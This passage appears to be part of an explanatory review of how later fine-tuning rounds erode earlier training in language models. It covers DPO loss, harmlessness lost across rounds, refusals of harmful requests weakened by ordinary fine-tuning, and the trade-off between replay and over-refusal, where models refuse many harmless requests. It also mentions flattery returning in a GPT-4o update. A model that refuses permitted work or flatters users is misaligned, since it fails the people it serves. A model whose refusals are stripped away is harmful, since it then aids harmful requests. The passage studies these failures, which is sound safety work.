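h = log [π(w) / π(l)] − log [π_ref(w) / π_ref(l)]

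which is how much further the model leans towards the preferred answer than the reference does. The loss on the pair is

L = −log σ(βh)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that the developers choose. When training starts, the model and the reference are the same, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as h rises, but by less and less. With β at 0.3, the value that Bhandari and colleagues used, the loss pushes on a pair with an h of 10 only about a tenth as hard as it did at the start.

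Developers have to choose a reference model for each round. Bhandari and colleagues used the model that the round started from. This resets h to 0 for every pair at the start of round 2, whatever round 1 achieved. If the new pairs resemble the old ones, the model gets a second full-strength push in the same direction. If they don't, nothing in the loss preserves what the model learned in round 1, because the reference affects the loss only through the new pairs.

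### Eight runs of two rounds

The run from earlier in which Bhandari and colleagues trained for harmlessness and then for helpfulness was one of eight. They trained the same Llama model with LoRA on four pairs of objectives, each in both orders:

- harmlessness and helpfulness in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences, where the two objectives come with almost entirely different prompts
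- verbosity and coherence in HelpSteer2, which has separate ratings for each quality
- harmlessness and helpfulness in PKU-SafeRLHF, where many harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer
- instruction following and honesty in UltraFeedback, where a good answer tends to do well on both

Each round was one pass through roughly 2,000 to 9,000 pairs. The table shows results for whichever objective was trained first. The margin is the average of βh over the test pairs, always with the original model as the reference. Accuracy is again the share of pairs on which the model favours the preferred answer more strongly than the original did, with 50% meaning no change.

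| Data | First objective, then second | Margin after round 1 | Margin after round 2 | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
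| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 5.33 | 13.11 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Accuracy on the first objective fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points in five of the eight runs and rose slightly in the other three. It never dropped back to 50%. In the runs where it fell, the model kept 34% to 83% of the accuracy it had gained in round 1.

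The biggest loss was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%, while helpfulness training cut the harmlessness margin by only 23.6%. The order of training explains little of this difference. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.51 when it came first, before the model had any helpfulness training, and by 0.50 when it came second. Helpfulness training lowered the harmlessness margin less in both positions, by 0.36 when it came first and 0.22 when it came second. The model therefore ended with similar margins in either order. The final helpfulness and harmlessness margins were 0.28 and 0.71 when harmlessness training came first, and 0.23 and 0.61 when it came second.

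Much of the "forgetting" on HH-RLHF is therefore probably a trade-off between two goals, and a model trained on both at once might have shown a similar loss. Only joint training on the same data could settle that.

HelpSteer2 has a clearer case of a later round damaging what an earlier one taught. Verbosity training alone barely changed the coherence margin (−0.005), but the same training after a round of coherence training reduced it by 0.21. The verbosity round did harm only when there was an earlier gain in coherence to lose. Order also mattered, as the coherence margin ended at 1.02 when coherence was trained last and 0.72 when it was trained first.

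### A strong signal, or a friendly second round

On PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 after helpfulness training. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the rise to the dataset's strong harmlessness signal, which produced a first-round margin about 15 times that on HH-RLHF.

But a strong signal explains only why harmlessness didn't fall. The rise more likely came from the helpfulness data. Without a prior harmlessness round, helpfulness training raised harmlessness accuracy from 50% to 73.5%. The preferred answers in that helpfulness set are mostly benign, so the second round reinforced the first. On HH-RLHF, which uses the same names for its objectives, helpfulness training alone lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%.

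UltraFeedback is an extreme case of this. The model already scored 84.3% on honesty after training on instruction following alone. The second round mostly continued the first round's training, so it is a poor model for the company's rounds, but it shows that a later round can help.

In the reverse order on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training, while helpfulness accuracy fell by almost 10 points. Both can be true only if fewer pairs improved on the original model and some of those improved a great deal, so the average hid the losses. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the clearer sign of damage, which seems right for a company with many different users.

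### Which preferences moved

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked individual test pairs, using a different score to keep long answers from dominating: the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. When they trained on HH-RLHF for harmlessness and then helpfulness, 47.5% of the harmlessness pairs improved in round 2, although the overall margin dropped by almost a quarter. In the other order, only 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved.

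The choice of score can reverse the result. Coherence training lowered the verbosity margin by 6.7%, but 60.9% of the verbosity pairs improved on the per-token score. The two texts in a verbosity pair tend to differ in length, so dividing by length probably matters more for verbosity than for any other objective in the study.

When the researchers sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer after round 1, the pairs with the strongest preferences usually changed most. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the preference by an average of 0.093 in the strongest quarter of helpfulness pairs and did not lower it in the weakest quarter. On UltraFeedback, the strongest quarter of honesty pairs gained 1.03 in the second round, while the weakest gained 0.02. Part of the HH-RLHF pattern could be an artefact of sorting, since the strongest pairs after round 1 include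 some that scored unusually high by luck, and those would tend to fall back. This can't explain the UltraFeedback result, because the strongest pairs there gained.

The HH-RLHF result means that the company's best-learned citation answers aren't necessarily safe, because they may lose more than other answers, even though they can also lose more before they fail.

### Gradients at right angles

If two objectives conflict directly, the cosine of the angle between their gradients should be strongly negative. Bhandari and colleagues tested for this during round 2. Typically every 100 steps, they calculated the cosine between the gradient for the current batch and the gradient for a fixed batch from the first objective. A cosine of −1 would mean that the gradients point in opposite directions, 0 that they are at right angles, and 1 that they point in the same direction.

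The average cosine in the eight runs was between −0.007 and 0.028, which corresponds to angles of 88.4 to 90.4 degrees. Across the whole adapter, round 2 changed the LoRA weights by 4.5% to 16.1% of the size they had reached in round 1, in a direction almost exactly perpendicular to them. The researchers conclude that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses, and suggest that the cause may be drift, an imbalance between strong and weak signals, or the absence of the old data.

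The measurements rule out the possibility that every step of round 2 reverses round 1. They are weaker evidence against conflict in general, because small cosines add up. An HH-RLHF round lasted about 281 steps. If each step had a cosine of −0.007 with the old objective's gradient and all the gradients were equally long, the round would push on the old loss about as much as two steps taken directly against it. Two such steps could do a fair amount of harm, because a loss changes fastest along its own gradient. The most negative cosine, −0.007, went with the largest loss, but the other runs show no clear pattern and each had only five to eight measurements.

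It would help to know the cosine between two batches of the same objective. If that is also close to zero because individual batches are noisy, −0.007 could be a substantial part of the signal. The optimiser also matters, because these cosines are computed from gradients rather than from the steps the model takes. Ruscio and colleagues found that those steps can harm an old task even when the current gradients do not.

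The adapter changes can interfere with each other even though they are at right angles. Suppose round 1 changes a weight matrix so that the output moves in direction u whenever the input has feature a. Round 2 then adds a change that moves the output by −u whenever the input has feature b. If a and b are perpendicular, the two changes are also perpendicular when written out as long lists of numbers. But for an input with both features, the second change cancels the first completely. After the citation and flattery rounds, a request for sources for an essay might be such an input.

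Bhandari and colleagues call their evidence suggestive. It covers only the LoRA weights, one fixed batch, one model and one random seed.

### Preferring an answer and giving it

All the scores in this experiment come only from the log-probabilities of answers written in advance, not from answers the model wrote. A model can favour the honest answer over the invented one in a pair and still write a different invented answer when a user asks the question.

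*அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026) reports this gap in the first of two Tamil language models that a small team built from scratch. After the team trained it twice with DPO, the model preferred the right answer in 96% of its own training pairs, but it was no better at declining questions it could not answer. Adding 800 examples of when not to answer changed how often the model declined, but did not make it decline the right questions. This is worrying because the company's citation round is meant to teach something very similar.

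### Three rounds with generated answers

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested answers that the model wrote itself. The researchers were developing a method to protect earlier objectives, and their baseline was plain DPO in three rounds, for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. The second and third rounds used data from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The researchers measured harmlessness as the share of harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test, for which a safety classifier accepted the model's answer.

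| Model and later data | Before any round | After harmlessness | After helpfulness | After truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 46.7% | 90.4% | 66.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 46.7% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 20.2% | – | 51.0% | 27.1% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 20.2% | – | 45.1% | 39.2% |

After three rounds, Llama 3 had kept 12% to 14% of the first round's gain and was again answering nearly half of the harmful requests. These figures come from separate comparisons of one, two and three objectives, so they may not follow a single model through all its rounds. The drop is so large that this probably doesn't change the conclusion much.

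Unlike the helpfulness lost on HH-RLHF, this loss of harmlessness can't be mostly due to the second objective alone. Helpfulness training on a Llama 3 model with no harmlessness round lowered the harmless rate by about 8 points, to 38.5%. After a harmlessness round, it lowered the rate by 24 points.

The truthfulness round is more worrying for the company, because truthfulness doesn't obviously conflict with harmlessness, yet the round lowered the harmless rate by 6 to 24 points. The helpfulness score hardly changed in the UltraFeedback run on Llama 3, and in the HelpSteer2 run it rose from 59.2 to 72.9. The helpfulness and truthfulness rounds drew on the same collections of everyday requests, while the harmlessness round used a different one. The model seems to have kept the behaviour that the later data still exercised and lost much of the rest.

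That may also explain why these results look so much worse than those of Bhandari and colleagues. Both studies took their harmlessness data from PKU-SafeRLHF, but Bhandari and colleagues also took their helpfulness data from it, while Lin, Xu and colleagues used general instructions. Lin, Xu and colleagues also trained for three passes instead of one, at twice the learning rate. The type of test may matter too, since a refusal that a model must generate can fail in its first few words, while a preference between two fixed answers changes gradually. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

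Their own method confines each new update to directions that the earlier one hardly uses. With it, Llama 3 gave harmless answers to 87.3% of the requests after all three rounds on the UltraFeedback data. Such a large improvement suggests that updates from different objectives do interfere. Their overlap may be too small to show in a cosine taken over all the weights, but large in the few directions on which refusals depend.

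### Six rounds

The longest sequence of broad behaviours is in *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on six tasks in turn, each with a supervised stage followed by a DPO stage. At the end, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the model's answers on each task against a reference answer, using a rubric written for that task. The table compares plain sequential training, replay, the paper's own method and joint training on all six tasks.

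| Task, in training order | Sequential | Replay | LifeAlign | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General instructions | 34.7 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 52.9 |
| 2. Matching human experts' answers | 37.7 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 56.4 |
| 3. Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | 50.2 | 47.9 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| 4. Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | 34.6 | 31.8 | 46.5 | 54.0 |
| 5. Safety (Safe-RLHF) | 43.1 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| 6. Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 66.9 | 64.9 | 73.4 | 68.6 |

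The average backward transfer was −9.2 points for sequential training and −6.7 for replay. The first figure may be unreliable, because Li and colleagues' table has at least one wrong number in the row for sequential training. It gives an average final score of 39.7, but the six task scores average 44.5. The averages for the other methods match their task scores.

After three further rounds, the harmlessness score was the same as in joint training. Helpfulness, which was followed immediately by a safety round, ended almost 20 points below its joint-training score. This agrees with the HH-RLHF runs, in which harmlessness training hurt helpfulness more than helpfulness training hurt harmlessness. Replay did not improve helpfulness. It recovered performance on the first two tasks, where the gap was large, but left the model below plain sequential training on tasks 3 and 4. The comparison with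 joint training doesn't isolate forgetting, however, because a model may also have learned a task less well in its own round.

Li and colleagues also tried the reverse order, and replay's backward transfer was −3.4 instead of −6.7. Part of that difference comes from the measure, because backward transfer leaves out the last task, which is different in the two orders. The choice of model mattered about as much. With the original order and the same amount of replay, backward transfer was −3.5 for a Mistral model and −2.6 for a Llama model, both similar in size to the Qwen model.

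The method had almost no net forgetting, with a backward transfer of +1.3. It adds two things to replay. The first reduces the loss on pairs for which the model already strongly favours the right answer, so that training concentrates on the others. The second drops the weakest components of each round's LoRA update and halves whatever part of it lies along the updates from earlier rounds, before adding it to the model. Replay alone had a backward transfer of −7.0 in this comparison. The first addition brought it to −4.5 and the second to almost exactly zero.

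The model did best when the researchers halved the shared part, and worse when they left it whole. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that later updates are nearly perpendicular to earlier ones, because perpendicular updates would have almost no shared part to halve. The supervised stage in each round used a learning rate 20 times that of the DPO stage, and it may have produced updates that overlap far more than DPO's do. If so, the near-perpendicular gradients are specific to gentle preference training, and the company shouldn't rely on them if it corrects citations with supervised fine-tuning.

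### A developer's repair rounds

Developers choose their objectives by looking at what the last version got wrong, whereas researchers choose theirs in advance. The second Tamil model, which has 2.5 billion parameters, is a detailed example of the developers' approach. Kumaresan and colleagues corrected it entirely with supervised fine-tuning.

After a first general run on 134,428 conversations, the model gave the wrong name for itself, mishandled harmful requests and messages from people in distress, treated irrelevant search results as answers, and got facts wrong. Three short rounds of training then targeted these four kinds of failure. Each round started from the best version of the round before, and replay made up 61% to 73% of its data. After the last round, the model gave a crisis helpline number in 7 of 10 test replies, up from none after the first of the three. Fully correct answers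 about its identity went from 6 to 8 out of 15.

Other faults survived all three rounds. The model still told users how to switch off the security logs on an office laptop, although the training data included 47 refusals for that scenario. The model never learned this correction, so later rounds could not have undone it.

In October 2026 the team opened this version to the public for four days. About two-thirds of the replies in the first two days were failures, mostly incoherent or off-topic. The team wrote new training data from these failures. Each example contains the model's wrong reply, the user's objection and a corrected reply, and only the corrected reply counts towards the loss.

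They first compared a short run on the repair data with one that used replay alone. The repair run scored 3 points higher on a 100-prompt chat test, but two replay runs that differed only in random seed scored 8.5 points apart. On a rerun with three seeds, the repair data scored 2.2 points lower than replay alone. Under their own rule, they should have stopped there, but they continued because they had promised visitors that their feedback would improve the model.

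The full repair round produced four versions, and none passed the tests the team had set in advance. Exact tool calls fell from 14 to 12 out of 25, which on its own could be chance. Translation did not change. The team compared replies to 108 held-out messages from the public trial before and after the round and found as many new failures as fixes. Two of the versions had also started to call themselves "Sangam". Earlier rounds had set out to correct the model's identity, so this is a real regression on an earlier correction, and it happened in a round that used replay.

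The cause is unclear. Repair examples made up about 27% of the data, and over 6,000 of the corrected replies opened with an apology, which probably didn't help. An audit found that the training software had been rounding away most of the updates, so only about 1% of the weights changed. If the audit is right, changing so few weights was enough to break some answers and fix others. Without two sets of replies from the same version, it is hard to say how much of this was random variation in the replies or in the readers' judgements.

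### Losing a behaviour in a joint run

After the repair round failed, Kumaresan and colleagues went back to the pretrained model and trained it once on nearly all their data, 170,386 conversations. This should have solved the problem if the cause was later rounds overwriting earlier ones. Chat improved a little and exact tool calls rose from 14 to 16, but the English-to-Tamil translation score fell from 54.3 to 47.6, well below the pretrained model's 55.1.

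The training data included translation throughout, but it had very little weight because examples count towards the loss in proportion to their length in tokens. A translation might be 20 tokens long and a chatty answer 1,000. Translation made up 1.4% of the tokens that the model trained on, and general conversation 59.3%. The next run, also from the pretrained model, raised translation to 20.6%, and the score rose to 56.9. The team also changed several other things, including the number of passes and the order of the data, and does not claim that the larger share alone explains the recovery.

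In a blind comparison on 100 new prompts, a language model serving as judge clearly preferred the model from that run to the one built up in rounds, but did not clearly prefer it to the one from the first joint run. When the team reread the old public messages, they again found that some failures had gone and others had appeared. Starting afresh removes one source of regressions, but others remain.

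### Whether GPT-4o forgot anything

The GPT-4o update that brought back flattery is more like that joint run than the repair round, since OpenAI's early explanation was that the mix of rewards had changed.

If forgetting means any measured loss after a later round, the episode probably doesn't qualify. OpenAI had no test that could have measured the loss, and the run may not have started from weights that had learned to restrain flattery. The earlier restraint may also have been a by-product of a reward for good answers in general, rather than a correction trained in after someone saw the model flatter people.

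Users had a model that behaved well and then one that didn't, which is a good reason to count the episode as a regression between versions. Whether it was also forgetting still matters, because the remedies differ. Replay and projection protect something that the starting weights already contain. If the starting weights never had the restraint, there is no earlier update to protect, and each new run has to produce the restraint again from its own mix of rewards. The Tamil joint run is somewhere in between. Its starting weights could translate, and the ability faded during training because so little of the loss depended on it. That is forgetting in the ordinary sense, though no later round was involved.

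The GPT-4o pattern is likely to recur if post-training only suppresses habits learned in pretraining. Those habits can return whenever a new round of training or a new mix of training signals weakens that suppression.

The company could therefore lose its citation fix even if it retrained on all three sets of examples together. "I don't have a source for that" is seven words long, while an explanation of resting pulse rates may run to several hundred. With equal numbers of each, the citation examples would make up only a few per cent of the tokens, about the same share as translation had when the Tamil model began to lose its ability to translate.

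## Refusals after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Researchers have measured the loss of refusals to harmful requests more than the loss of any other trained behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, were the first to show clearly that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these refusals. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass through Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, then sent each model 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat.

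Most later studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. In the tests below, the testers send these requests without trying to trick the model. This rate has to be read alongside the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, because a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0% for attack success. Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program.

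### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models with LoRA in three rounds, one each for completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. Each round had 5,000 examples and no safety data. They ran the tasks in all six orders. After every round they sent the model 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test, and a classifier judged the answers. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, which started at 52.1% for Mistral-7B and 5.8% for Llama-3-8B.

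| Order of rounds | Mistral, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Llama, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, summaries, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
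| Summaries, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |

Both models ended above their starting rate in every order, averaging 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. The final rate varied across orders by 18 points for Mistral and 32 for Llama. Little of that variation is due to chance, because three runs of the same order with different random seeds typically ended within one to three points of their average.

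On both models, the rate ended highest when science questions came last. Yet a first round of science questions raised Llama's rate only from 5.8% to 10.4%, so a company that tested a single round would have thought them nearly harmless. A first round of code raised Llama's rate to 30.4%, but a last round of code lowered the rate in all four cases, by as much as 15 points on Mistral.

Those drops may not mean that the models started refusing again. The classifier counts any answer without harmful content as safe, even a garbled one, and a model just fine-tuned on 5,000 code examples may answer other requests in code, as the Qwen models did in Harmon and colleagues' tests.

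Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also split the code data into three rounds of about 1,667 examples each. The attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama, compared with 7.1 and 24.6 points after a single round on all 5,000 examples. A sequence of rounds can therefore weaken refusals even when the task stays the same. Splitting the same amount of training into rounds weakened refusals much more on Mistral but made little difference on Llama, though each figure comes from one run.

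On Google's Gemma-2-9B, the same three tasks raised the average rate only from 2.1% to 8.5%, with a worst case of 15.4%. All these models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, but newer and larger ones can lose refusals too. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reports that the safety score of Qwen3-8B fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0 during fine-tuning on 5,000 everyday examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that one pass through the same kind of data made three chat models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, substantially more harmful.

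### A shift towards compliance

The models also refused fewer harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the average over-refusal rate fell from 13.0% to 4.0% on Mistral and from 72.4% to 12.3% on Llama after three rounds of fine-tuning. The rounds covered code, summaries and science questions, and were not intended to reduce over-refusal.

Part of what looks like forgotten safety training is a general shift towards compliance, which can be pictured as a higher threshold for refusal. A model that needs stronger signs of danger before it refuses will refuse fewer requests of every kind, even if it tells harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before.

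The figures only partly fit this. Before the rounds of fine-tuning, Llama withheld harmful answers to 94.2% of the harmful requests and refused 72.4% of the hard harmless ones, a gap of about 22 points. Afterwards the figures were 66.5% and 12.3%, a gap of 54 points, so by this rough measure the model had become better at telling the two apart. But Llama had refused only 4.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an easier harmless set, and the gap measured with that set shrank from 89 points to 62. Mistral's gap shrank with both sets. The easier set is probably the better guide for a company whose users mostly ask ordinary questions, and by that measure both models got worse.

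Qi, Zeng and colleagues had suggested both forgetting and a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as explanations in 2023. If the company's third round consists only of medical questions with full answers, the needless refusals will probably disappear, but that training could also weaken the citation fix and refusals that the model should keep.

### Safety training before or after a task

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model loses safety training more readily than other training. They paired three question-answering tasks with three safety tasks: labelling statements as toxic or not, answering questions designed to expose social bias, and responding gracefully to criticism of an unsafe remark. They then fine-tuned a pretrained Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on each pair in both orders.

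The safety task lost more accuracy than the question-answering task in all nine pairs. Accuracy on the safety task fell by an average of 18 points when the model was trained on question answering afterward, while accuracy on question answering fell about 4 points when the order was reversed. After one pair of rounds, the model's accuracy at spotting toxic statements fell 10 points further for the worst-affected demographic group than it did overall.

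Ung and colleagues explain the difference by curvature. At the end of a round that has fitted its data well, the gradient of the old loss is close to zero, so the overlap rule predicts almost no damage. The next term in the approximation then matters most:

change in L_A ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here L_A is the loss on the earlier task, Δθ is the change in the weights during the later round, and H, the Hessian, measures how quickly the gradient of L_A changes as the weights move. If H is large, the model is at the bottom of a narrow valley, and a small move in any steep direction raises the loss a lot. Ung and colleagues found sharper valleys for two of the three safety tasks, and sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, a strong fit but one based on only six tasks.

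A simpler reason for part of the gap is that accuracy had more room to fall on the safety tasks. The model reached 91% to 98% on those tasks, but only 61% on one question-answering task with yes-or-no answers, where guessing would give 50%. The safety tasks also did not test refusals. Ung and colleagues avoided a chat model because its refusals would have complicated the measurements.

They also found that retraining on 5% of the original safety data, about 110 examples, nearly restored the lost performance. Such quick recovery may be a sign of masking. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) likewise notes that a model can stop refusing while its internal activity still indicates that a request is harmful.

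### What it costs to keep refusals

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried to preserve the refusals by mixing the same 500 examples into every round. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They used the examples for supervised replay, which trained the model on the supplied answers, and for distillation, which trained it to reproduce the original model's logits for those answers.

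These are averages over three of the six orders, with over-refusal measured on the hard harmless prompts:

| | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three rounds, no replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
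| Supervised replay and distillation | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Supervised replay cut Mistral's attack success rate to 1.0% but raised over-refusal on hard harmless prompts from 13.0% to 66.4%. Even on XSTest, over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 28.0%. The scores on the three tasks did not reflect this increase. Mistral's final code score, for example, was between 53.2 and 54.1 out of 100 with every method. A developer who tested only the new tasks and harmful requests would therefore have missed the over-refusal.

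However, supervised replay made the model's original correction much stronger as well as preserving it. The original Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests, and after supervised replay it complied with 1%. Much of the over-refusal comes from this stronger correction. Distillation comes closer to pure retention, and it added only about 5 points of over-refusal on Mistral and 3 on Llama.

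Distillation also preserves the model's faults. Llama kept refusing harmful requests, but it also kept refusing nearly three-quarters of the hard harmless ones. If the company distilled from the round 2 model in its third round, it would protect the citation and flattery fixes but also some of the needless medical refusals that round 3 is supposed to remove. It could leave medical questions out of the distillation examples, but it would have to know in advance which kinds of answer to exclude.

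The mix of examples affects both over-refusal and attack success. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests among the 500, Mistral's over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points in the two orders that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried, while attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. They also tried a method without replay, which filters the finished updates to fit the direction of the model's original instruction tuning. On Llama, it lowered attack success from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same setting did not help on Mistral.

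In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested how few safety examples are enough. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples, and a scoring model rated the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 4. The score was 2.37 with no safety examples and 1.84 with 100 picked at random. With 100 chosen to be clear refusals covering many types of harm, it was as low as 1.39, which is 41% below the score with no safety examples. (The paper's abstract puts the added data at 0.05%, but 100 in 20,000 is 0.5%.) With 1,000 random examples the score was 0.57, but at that size careful selection helped little and over-refusal had risen noticeably.

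Adding a small number of safety examples to the fine-tuning data does not always work well. When Qi, Zeng and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, its rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, four times the 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

Pham and colleagues do not describe their main model as a chat version, so the safety examples may have been teaching it to refuse for the first time. Their side experiment is more useful for judging retention. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3 and its instruction-tuned version on the same Alpaca data with 100 random safety examples, and the harm scores were 1.80 and 0.83, respectively. This is close to the comparison the company would need before calling a correction masked. The instruction-tuned model had clearly kept some benefit from its earlier training, but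 without a run that added no safety examples, it is unclear how much the 100 examples lowered its score.

### The first few words

Fine-tuning a model to summarise texts can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. This may be because refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version complied with 68.6% of the requests, but with only 2% to 16% when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

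The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that opening. Suppose a pretrained model begins a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and then completes it with probability 0.8, for an overall probability of 0.72. Refusal training can cut the first probability to 0.01 without changing the second, which lowers the overall probability to 0.008. If a later round of ordinary, harmless questions teaches the model to start every reply by doing the task, and the first probability rises to 0.3, the overall probability rises to 0.24.

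The researchers compared the probabilities that chat models and their pretrained versions assigned to each token of the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. They attribute this to the training data and the rewards. People who write example answers don't start to comply and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalized for harmful text later in an answer.

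If this is right, protecting the first few tokens should protect the refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested that with a modified loss that multiplies the usual gradient for each token by a weight

w = 2σ(β Δ)

where Δ is the log-probability that the original chat model gave the token minus the log-probability that the current model gives it, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start Δ is 0 and w is 1, so training is normal. Once the current model makes a token e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as before, Δ is −1. With β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w has by then fallen to 0.24. With β at 0.1, the value for tokens after the fifth, it is still 0.95. The model can therefore learn the body of the new answers freely, but its openings can't drift far.

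With the modified loss, Llama-2-7B-Chat kept most of its refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, while fine-tuning with the modified loss raised it to only 3.2%. The rate after training on database queries was 15.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2% with the modified loss, and after school mathematics it was 3.3% and 2.0%. The modified loss reduced performance on the new tasks only slightly, except in mathematics, where the score dropped from 41.7% to 37.4%. The pretrained model's attack success rate was 68.6%, so by this measure even ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries left about two-thirds of the refusal training in place.

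This explanation does not account for differences between models. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable", and its changes from the pretrained model were just as concentrated in the first tokens. Yet ordinary fine-tuning on the same three tasks raised its attack success rate only from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9%. A shallow correction may be easy to lose, but some other factor must affect whether a given round of fine-tuning removes it.

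Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained refusals with DPO in stages and made unsafe continuations much less likely deep into the answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the effect was 2.7 times that of ordinary DPO. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model trained to return to a refusal after starting a harmful answer lost less of its safety when they later fine-tuned it on ordinary data.

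### The refusal direction

Other researchers record a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests and average each set. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction, and earlier work on 13 open models found that refusals depended heavily on it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that this direction drifted in all three models it tracked during instruction tuning, mostly in the early stages, and suggests that the drift may be one cause of the safety loss. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that preserving the internal geometry of refusal helped two models keep refusing harmful requests while they learned school mathematics.

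Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results make the direction look like a poor gauge of safety. They compared the direction after three rounds with the original by the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means that nothing has turned:

| | Mistral, cosine | Mistral, attack success | Llama, cosine | Llama, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
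| Distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |

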